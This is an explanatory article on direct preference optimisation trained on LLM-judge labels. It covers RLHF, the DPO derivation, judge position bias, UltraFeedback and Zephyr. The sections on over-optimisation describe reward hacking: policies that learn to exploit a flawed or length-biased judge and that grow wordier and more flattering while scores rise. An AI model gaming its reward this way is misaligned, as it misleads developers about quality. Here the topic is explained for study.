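# Direct preference optimisation with an LLM judge choosing the preferred outputs

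## What preference training is and what an LLM judge does

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model using pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. At first people supplied the labels. Many developers now use a second language model, called an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model), to pick the better answer for a fraction of the price. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce the kind of answer the judge prefers. Up to a point, this also gives people more of what they want, but it is still unclear where that point lies and whether labels from people run into the same limit.

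### From example answers to comparisons

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In this sense the model is a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the policy as π(y|x), the probability of output y for prompt x. Preference training makes some outputs more probable and others less.

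A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting how a web page continues is a different task from following an instruction. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and further training raises the probability of those answers. Ouyang's team, at OpenAI, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

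*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) observes that training on example answers does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both depart from the written example. Such training also pulls the model towards the poor examples as well as the good ones, and somebody has to write them all. Judging is easier than writing. A reader who could not write a good summary of a court ruling may still see which of two summaries is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this among the main reasons why preference data works, and extends the point to AI labellers. However, a comparison shows only that the chosen output is better than the rejected one, so the chosen output may still be mediocre or even wrong.

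### The older route: a reward model and reinforcement learning

Before DPO, developers mostly trained models on comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. The standard example is Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

First, people compare outputs. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, whose rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. Second, the developers fit a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. They adjust it until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects the numbers to the choices:

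P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. These percentages depend only on the difference between the scores, so a score has no meaning on its own.

In the third step, the policy generates answers to further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

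Left to itself, the third step would chase the score anywhere. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, with π₀ for the reference model, the full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Beta (β) sets how heavily departures from the reference model count. The logarithm in this formula, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows fastest when the policy favours outputs that the reference model would almost never produce.

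Suppose only two answers to a prompt are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If training moves the policy to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. At 90% and 10% it is about 0.37. A shift four times as large has cost some eighteen times as much. With β at 0.1, the second policy loses 0.037 from its average reward, and the move pays only if it earns more than that from the reward model. (KL divergence is not a true distance. Measured from the reference model to the policy instead, the second figure would be 0.51.)

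According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores become less reliable the further outputs move from that data. DPO keeps the pairs, the reference model and β, but rearranges the same mathematics to train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

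Either route can use offline or online labels. Offline labels are collected in one round before training, and the policy then learns from a fixed file. Online labels are collected during training and cover the policy's newest outputs. Stiennon's team took an intermediate approach. They sent large batches of pairs to labellers, retrained on everything collected so far, and repeated. A fixed file is simpler, but it becomes outdated as training changes the policy and it starts producing outputs that nobody has compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prefer fresh labels for this reason. Getting fresh labels from humans requires keeping people available throughout a training run, whereas an LLM judge can label at any time.

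### The forms of an LLM judge

When a language model replaces the people in the first step, RLHF becomes reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The term comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had a model compare answers using written principles. DPO can use the same labels, although it involves no reinforcement learning. AI labels are attractive largely because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label less than a cent. At those rates, 60,000 comparisons cost at least $60,000 from people and under $600 from a model.

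*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates generative judges, which write a judgement in words, from discriminative judges, which developers fine-tune to output only a score. The reward model in RLHF is a discriminative judge. People usually use "LLM judge" to mean a generative one, often a general-purpose chat model with a suitable prompt.

With that prompt, the developer can have the judge score one answer or choose between two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical scoring prompt, in which the judge is told to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The developer turns scores into preference pairs by taking a higher-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. For direct comparison, Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models.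 That prompt lists qualities such as relevance, depth and level of detail, and tells the judge to explain its choice briefly before giving a verdict of A, B or a tie.

Some prompts add a rubric, a list of criteria for the answer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes rubric-based evaluation, in which the judge gives a yes or no on each criterion instead of one overall impression. If the request is to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, one criterion might be that the answer contains exactly five, and another that each comes from a different culture and period.

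The judge's prompt can also include a correct or exemplary answer for comparison. This reference answer gives the judge a target for accuracy and, according to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), discourages it from rewarding length and irrelevant detail. (It is unrelated to the reference model in the KL penalty.) A reference-free judge sees only the original prompt and the output. Some tasks, such as writing a poem, may have no suitable reference answer. But if the task is a sum and a reference-free judge cannot work out the answer, it has to go by how convincing the solution looks.

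### Why the judge sees each pair twice

When an LLM judge compares two answers, the order in which it sees them can change its verdict, which is called position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian at a fixed length, then showed pairs of the summaries to four judges in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the winner in between 24% and 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The bias usually favoured the summary next to the article, whether it came first or second.

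The summaries in that experiment were very similar, and the researchers thought the judge relied on position when the summaries differed little in quality. Letting the judge answer "equal" and having it reflect on each criterion before giving a verdict reduced the disagreement between orders by 44–65%.

LLM judges differ considerably in how consistent their verdicts are. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers and reports inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for the much weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct. Zhou and colleagues took verdicts that were right when the better answer came first and counted how many became wrong when it came second. The share was 53% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 8% for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Rubrics do not eliminate this position bias, since *Am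 I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) documents it in rubric-based judging too.

The common precaution is to run every pair in both orders and trust the verdict only if the same answer wins twice. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts matched the known right choice on 47–51% of the pairs where the order mattered, which is close to inevitable because a judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other. On the stable pairs, the match was 60–69%. Filtering out the flips therefore removes labels that are little better than chance, but about a third of the remaining labels may still be wrong.

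### One pair from start to finish

The prompt, for example, can be a post from the Reddit threads that Stiennon and colleagues used. In it, a 20-year-old man says he has his first proper date the next day, with someone he met at a festival a few days earlier. They will cycle for half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. Two models summarise the post. Summary A says that he has a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and what to do. Summary B says that it is his first ever date, they are cycling to the beach, and he is nervous, excited and looking for advice.

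The judge's prompt contains the post, both summaries and a criterion, such as how well each summary conveys the post to someone who cannot read the original. Suppose the judge chooses B and explains that it includes the first date and the cycling, which A omits. The developer swaps the order of the summaries, and the judge chooses B again. The developer then adds the post to the training file, with B as the chosen output and A as the rejected one. The file usually leaves out the judge's explanation and any indication of how close the decision was. If A had won the second time, the developer could have dropped the pair or recorded a tie.

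A person might reasonably have picked A, because only A mentions that the two had already met, which the writer of the post stresses. Such disagreement is normal. In Stiennon's project, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model's score or a judge's verdict stands in for what people want from the output. Over-optimisation is further training that raises the score while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower definition that counts only cases where true quality declines. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

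Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. They trained several policies against one reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with ones that people had written. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the labellers' preference fell increasingly far below what the reward model predicted, until people liked the summaries less as their scores rose.

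Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. A developer can detect overfitting by applying the same measure to fresh data. As Lambert explains, an over-optimised policy can pass that check because it has become better at earning a flawed score, on new prompts as well as old.

Random mistakes in the labels don't explain the fall in quality either. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for noise, but true quality still goes up. If quality and noise vary equally, an output that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better in true quality. A fall in quality must have another cause, such as errors that depend on features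 of the output that the policy can change.

Position bias does little harm here if the developer shuffles the order of the answers, because the policy can't control where its answer appears. A judge's preference for longer answers is more of a problem, because the policy can learn to write longer ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. If that is right, a judge's consistency is little reassurance, because the policy can learn to exploit a consistent error.

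Reward hacking is the term closest in meaning to over-optimisation, and some authors use the two interchangeably. Gao and colleagues treat over-optimisation of a reward model as a special case of reward hacking. A hack is a particular trick, such as repeating rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's score, whereas over-optimisation is a growing gap between the training score and a separate measure of quality. The gap can grow without any identifiable trick, as answers become slightly wordier and more flattering with each round. Because the training score keeps rising, a developer can detect the problem only with a second measurement, from people, from known correct answers, or from an evaluation judge other than the one that supplied the labels.

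## The original method: DPO on summaries and dialogue, 2023

In 2023 the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO is awkward to run because the policy has to generate new outputs throughout training, and because it needs a fourth network besides the policy, the reference model and the reward model. This network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect, and Liu and colleagues say it adds significantly to the computing and memory required. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a developer can do without the reward model, the critic and the new outputs. They solved the RLHF objective mathematically, and their solution turns preference pairs into an ordinary loss function, a number that training minimises.

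### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every output y to a prompt x a single hidden reward r(x, y). This strong assumption rules out circular preferences, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats all labellers as sharing one scale. When they don't, training tends to favour the majority's preferences over the minority's, according to Liu and colleagues.

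For any given reward, exactly one policy maximises the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, with π₀ again as the reference model:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward. The partition function, Z(x), is the sum of these products over all possible outputs. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

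To prove the formula, Rafailov and colleagues divide the objective by −β and rearrange it. Maximising the original objective is then equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π*.

Suppose again that a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each 50%. If the first answer's reward is higher by 0.1 and β is 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the best policy gives it a probability of 73%. With β at 0.5, the same difference in reward raises that probability only to 55%.

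The formula holds only if the policy can be any distribution, a condition that *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states explicitly. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, so it may not represent π* exactly. The reference model must also give every output some probability, because any output with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

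Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ outputs of just ten tokens. Rafailov's team therefore turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for outputs that the policy favours more than the reference model does and negative for those it favours less. The second term still contains Z(x), but Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term cancels:

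P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π*(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π*(B|x) / π₀(B|x)])

Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and adjusts π until the labels in the file become as probable as possible. For a chosen output y_w and a rejected output y_l, this gives the DPO loss:

margin = β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)]

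loss = −log σ(margin)

This step assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities and that the pairs cover the outputs that matter. The loss has no term for an output that isn't in any pair.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't restrict which preferences the method can learn, provided β and all the reference model's probabilities are above zero. Reward functions that differ only by an amount set by the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Each set of such functions contains exactly one that is β times a log-ratio. Fitting the policy therefore also fits a reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

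### One pair in numbers

The gradient of the loss shows how a single pair changes the policy:

gradient = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) weights each pair by the probability, under the policy's current implicit rewards, that the rejected output would be preferred. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore have the largest effect.

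Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen output and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen output and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5.

| | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
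|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training (policy equals reference model) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Log-ratios +2 and −3, label as given | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Same log-ratios, label swapped | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

If the labeller picked the wrong output, the calculation stays the same, because the loss includes only which output was preferred, not who chose it, how sure they were or whether they were right. When the policy already favours the better output, a wrong label gets more weight in the update than a right one (0.622 against 0.378 in this example).

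Random labelling errors partly cancel out. If 70% of the labels on very similar pairs favour one kind of output and 30% favour the other, the training updates balance at a margin of about 0.85, and the policy still favours the majority's choice. A consistent bias, such as a preference for length, does not cancel out because there are no opposing labels.

The weight never reaches zero, so a pair with a single label keeps increasing the margin between its two outputs' log-ratios. Two related losses, IPO and SLiC, set a finite target for the margin. In DPO, β determines how large the margin must be before the weight becomes small. The weight falls to 0.05 at a margin of about 29 when β is 0.1, but at only about 6 when β is 0.5.

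Rafailov's team also tried a cruder method, unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen outputs and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight or a reference model. On Reddit posts, the trained model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. Lowering the probability of bad outputs without a limit can damage everything else the model writes.

### What a training run needs

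For each pair, the developer needs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs under both the policy and the reference model. The code for the loss takes about a dozen lines. Training uses only these two models, and neither has to generate text during it.

Ideally, the reference model writes both outputs in every pair, but developers often reuse public preference data written by another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues started from the supervised model that produced the data, if it was available. Otherwise, they fine-tuned a model on only the chosen outputs and used it as the reference model, so that the outputs in the data were at least fairly probable under it. They set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, and trained in batches of 64 pairs.

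### The 2023 experiments

#### Film reviews

In the first experiment, the policy was given the first two to eight tokens of film reviews from IMDb and had to continue them in a positive tone. GPT-2-large, a 2019 OpenAI model that the team had fine-tuned on reviews, wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. This gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total. A sentiment classifier, rather than a person, scored each continuation, and the more positive one in each pair became the chosen output. The same classifier measured the results, so the experiment tested how well each method optimises for a known target, not whether people liked the reviews.

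The team did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and plotted the classifier's score against the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO had the highest score at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly instead of a learned reward model. A flawed reward model can't explain that version's lower score, so the cause must be the reinforcement learning itself or how the team ran it.

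#### Reddit summaries

For summaries, the researchers used Reddit posts and the human preferences that Stiennon's team collected. They started from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of unseen posts with the human-written ones.

DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%, both at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable tokens. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone brought little improvement. DPO also had a higher peak win rate than best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N summaries and a reward model picks one.

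The researchers then tested both models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO kept its lead. At temperature 0, its summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

#### Single-turn dialogue

The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), which contains 170,000 conversations, each ending with two possible replies and a label for the one a person chose as better. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the reference model was a copy fine-tuned on the chosen replies. GPT-4 compared each method's reply with the chosen one on test conversations with a single exchange.

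DPO was the only method that improved on the chosen replies with a modest amount of computation. Its results were similar to or better than those of best-of-128 sampling, which needs 128 replies to every question. The researchers had no working PPO model for comparison, because they could not find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available one beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. They treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

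### Checking GPT-4 against people

GPT-4 evaluated the summaries and dialogue responses but supplied no training labels. Any bias in its judgments could therefore distort the reported win rates without changing what the models wrote.

To check how far they could trust GPT-4, Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, and asked each to compare 25 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. One summary in each pair came from PPO at temperature 0. The other came from DPO, from the supervised model (SFT in the table) or from PPO at temperature 1, which writes much worse summaries. GPT-4 judged the pairs with two prompts. The simple prompt was to pick the summary that better covered the most important points, and the concise prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant detail.

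| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate according to people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement between GPT-4 (simple) and people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement between GPT-4 (concise) and people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
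| Agreement between two people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and the researchers concluded that it was a reasonable stand-in. But by win rate, people preferred DPO to PPO, whereas GPT-4 with the simple prompt slightly preferred PPO, so a developer using only that prompt would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

Both results are possible because disagreements can go mostly one way. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 and the volunteers disagreed on 30% of the DPO judgements, and GPT-4's win rate for DPO was 11 points lower than theirs. If both win rates cover the same pairs, about two-thirds of the disagreements went against DPO. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 with the simple prompt chose longer, more repetitive summaries more often than people did. They used the concise prompt for their main summary results because its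 win rates were closer to the human ones, but they needed human judgements to make that comparison.

The human evidence is also limited. With 272 judgements, the margin of error on 58% is about six percentage points, and somewhat more because most pairs had two human judges. Of GPT-4's two figures, 54% and 47%, only the first falls within that range. The volunteers judged only summaries, so the dialogue results rely on GPT-4 alone.

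The paper's examples show how GPT-4 could misjudge dialogue. Asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the reply that people had chosen in the dataset, "11", and called it direct and accurate. Another prompt asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, and GPT-4 praised the detail in a DPO reply that wrongly described African Americans as the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States at the time.

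### Later comparisons with reinforcement learning

DPO remains in use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, tests settings for offline and online DPO and ways of combining them. Researchers have disputed since 2024 whether DPO is better than reinforcement learning, and much depends on how well they run each method.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues argued that PPO had often done badly in academic tests because it was poorly tuned. On introductory programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 39% before PPO, 18% after a basic version of PPO, and 44% after a version with three changes, including much larger batches. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the tuned PPO model's replies in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest tied. On harder programming contest problems, the DPO model wrote meaningless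 code and solved nothing, while PPO improved on the supervised model.

Part of their explanation is that the loss has no term for outputs outside the pairs. In their example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third zero. The only labelled pair ranks the first answer above the second. DPO can minimise its loss by giving the first answer 10%, the second zero and the third 90%, although nobody has judged the third. This can't happen with PPO, because the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes.

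This example breaks a condition of the 2023 derivation, that the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability. A milder form of the problem can occur even when that condition holds. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although no preference pair included it. They also proved that every policy PPO can reach by exploiting a flawed reward model also minimises the DPO loss, so leaving out the reward model does not protect against its mistakes.

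A broader comparison found a smaller gap. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. Its largest leads were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it trailed by 2.5 points on truthfulness. The choice of preference data mattered far more. When the model was trained with DPO on each of 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

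PPO differs from standard DPO in both its algorithm and its data, because it trains on the policy's newest outputs. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the data by using the same loss, IPO, with both old and new outputs. New outputs gave better results at the same KL divergence on all four datasets. The new outputs needed no extra human labels, because the model that labelled them had learned from the same pairs as the offline policy. The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which output in a pair people preferred, but they wrote worse outputs.

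*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with DPO itself, comparing it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has no critic and instead scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The model being trained was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked maths answers against known solutions, and a reward model chose the best and worst of several replies to general requests.

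| Training method | Correct on the Math500 test | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and offline DPO did much worse. DPO still scored 58.9% on the maths test when Lanchantin and colleagues updated the model that wrote the answers only once every 100 training steps, so the outputs didn't have to be completely new. The win rates should be treated more cautiously than the maths scores because they depend on an LLM judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 60% rather than 83%, although the four methods ranked in the same order.

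New outputs may explain only part of the gap. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which an explicit reward model accounted for a substantial part of it.

Results from 2026 make a general ranking of post-training methods look unlikely. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models of four sizes on school maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO solved 58% of the test problems and DPO solved 49%. At seven billion, where Li did not run GRPO, DPO reached 84%, and the method that was worst at 1.5 billion came first. On a harder maths test, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within about half a point of one another. Li also compared 19 modified versions of DPO with the original, and none was significantly better.

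*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found that DPO and online GRPO both scored about 94% on school maths, as did the starting model. On competition problems, GRPO scored 20% and DPO 13%, but there were only 30 problems, so GRPO solved six and DPO four.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-5.2 as the evaluation judge. After training on the human preferences in HH-RLHF, offline DPO beat the supervised model in 84% of comparisons, compared with 81% for PPO and 82% for both GRPO and online DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, GRPO led offline DPO by 74% to 69%, and online DPO did no better than offline DPO.

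Online training had a large advantage in Lanchantin's experiments but almost none in He's. This may be because new outputs help only if they are labelled reliably. Lanchantin's team had exact answers for maths and one of the best available reward models for everything else, whereas the reward models in He's experiments were trained on the same preference data as offline DPO.

### A question about over-optimisation

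In the dialogue experiment, the DPO model's win rate peaked fairly early and then fell slightly as training continued. At the end of their paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation appears in DPO and whether this fall was an example of it. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but their proof shows that the policy contains an implicit one, which can be just as wrong about outputs that nobody has compared.

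He and colleagues later saw a clearer version of the same pattern on HH-RLHF. As the DPO policy moved away from the reference model, it kept getting better at picking the human-preferred reply in pairs it had not trained on, but its win rate against the reference model rose and then fell. The win rate of a GRPO run on the same data did not fall over the range they tested. When they weakened the penalties on online methods, however, those policies' implicit rewards eventually ranked the human-preferred reply lower in more than half of the unseen pairs. All the original preferences in these experiments came from people, as in Stiennon's.

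## Training on preferences labelled by GPT-4: UltraFeedback, Zephyr and later open models

In the 2023 DPO experiments on summaries and dialogue, people chose the preferred outputs and GPT-4 only measured the results. By the end of that year, developers of open models were also using GPT-4 to choose the preferred outputs. A group led from Tsinghua University used it to score about a quarter of a million answers and released the scores as the UltraFeedback dataset. A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, then used DPO on those scores to train Zephyr, a small chat model, without human labels.

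### Building UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* to give open-source developers the kind of preference data that large companies buy from human labellers. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Some were questions that had false premises or invited common misconceptions, and others came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

For each prompt, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which generated 255,864 answers in total. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia-12B and included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models from one family tend to write in a similar style. If the pool had included only the best of them, that style would have been associated with high scores, and a model trained on the data could have learned the style instead of the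 quality.

GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer admits uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. The prompt described what each score meant and included all four answers, so that GPT-4 would score them by the same standard. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for each score. The scores yield 340,025 preference pairs, nearly three times as many as the largest human-labelled dataset in the team's comparison.

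As a check, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets of human preferences. It picked the answer people preferred in 67% of pairs, and adding human-labelled data to its training raised this to 71%. They then used the stronger reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model with PPO. The chat model's average win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose by 17 points, but its average score on a set of question-answering tests rose by only one.

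### From scores to pairs: Zephyr

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built Zephyr from Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. Then they averaged the four UltraFeedback scores for each answer, took the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen output, and picked the rejected output at random from the other three. Random selection gave more varied and more difficult pairs than using the lowest-scoring answer would have.

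This conversion discards most of what GPT-4 wrote. Suppose four answers have average scores of 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 1.5. DPO treats a pair scored 4.5 and 4.25 the same as a pair scored 4.5 and 1.5, even though the answers in the first pair are almost equally good.

The team set β to 0.1, used batches of 32 pairs and went through the data three times. Training typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. This was higher than Llama 2 Chat 70B (6.86), which is ten times the size and was trained by Meta on a large amount of human feedback, but lower than GPT-3.5 (7.94). On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 91% of comparisons and Llama 2 Chat 70B won 93%.

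Tunstall and colleagues also tested which steps mattered, using a single pass of DPO:

| Training of Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, without fine-tuning first | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's conversations | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| The same, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

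Preference training improved the MT-Bench score, but the 0.4-point gain on AlpacaEval was well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on the best answers alone made the model worse on both tests.

After one pass through the data, the policy ranked almost every training pair correctly, which is a sign of overfitting, but its MT-Bench score kept improving up to the third pass. The policy may still have been over-optimised, because GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the test scores. The paper names this reliance on GPT-4 as its main limitation, since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers that may be wrong and models trained on its own output.

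One of their hand-picked examples shows how such errors can go unnoticed. A company spends $8,000 in its first year, then halves its spending each year. Zephyr correctly calculated the third year's spending as $2,000, but added that the three-year total was $12,000, when its own figures add up to $14,000.

### Why developers use a judge

The main reason is cost. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the GPT-4o labels for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, cost about $10,000. The labels covered around 271,000 pairs, so each pair cost about four cents, even though it required 16 scores (four answers on four criteria). Human labels for the same number of pairs would have cost about $271,000 at Lambert's minimum of a dollar each.

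A judge is also faster, because a developer can send it thousands of requests at once, and it applies a fairly stable standard. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 compare answers directly and also score each answer separately. When both methods gave a clear winner, the two agreed 97% of the time. With ties included, agreement fell to 70%.

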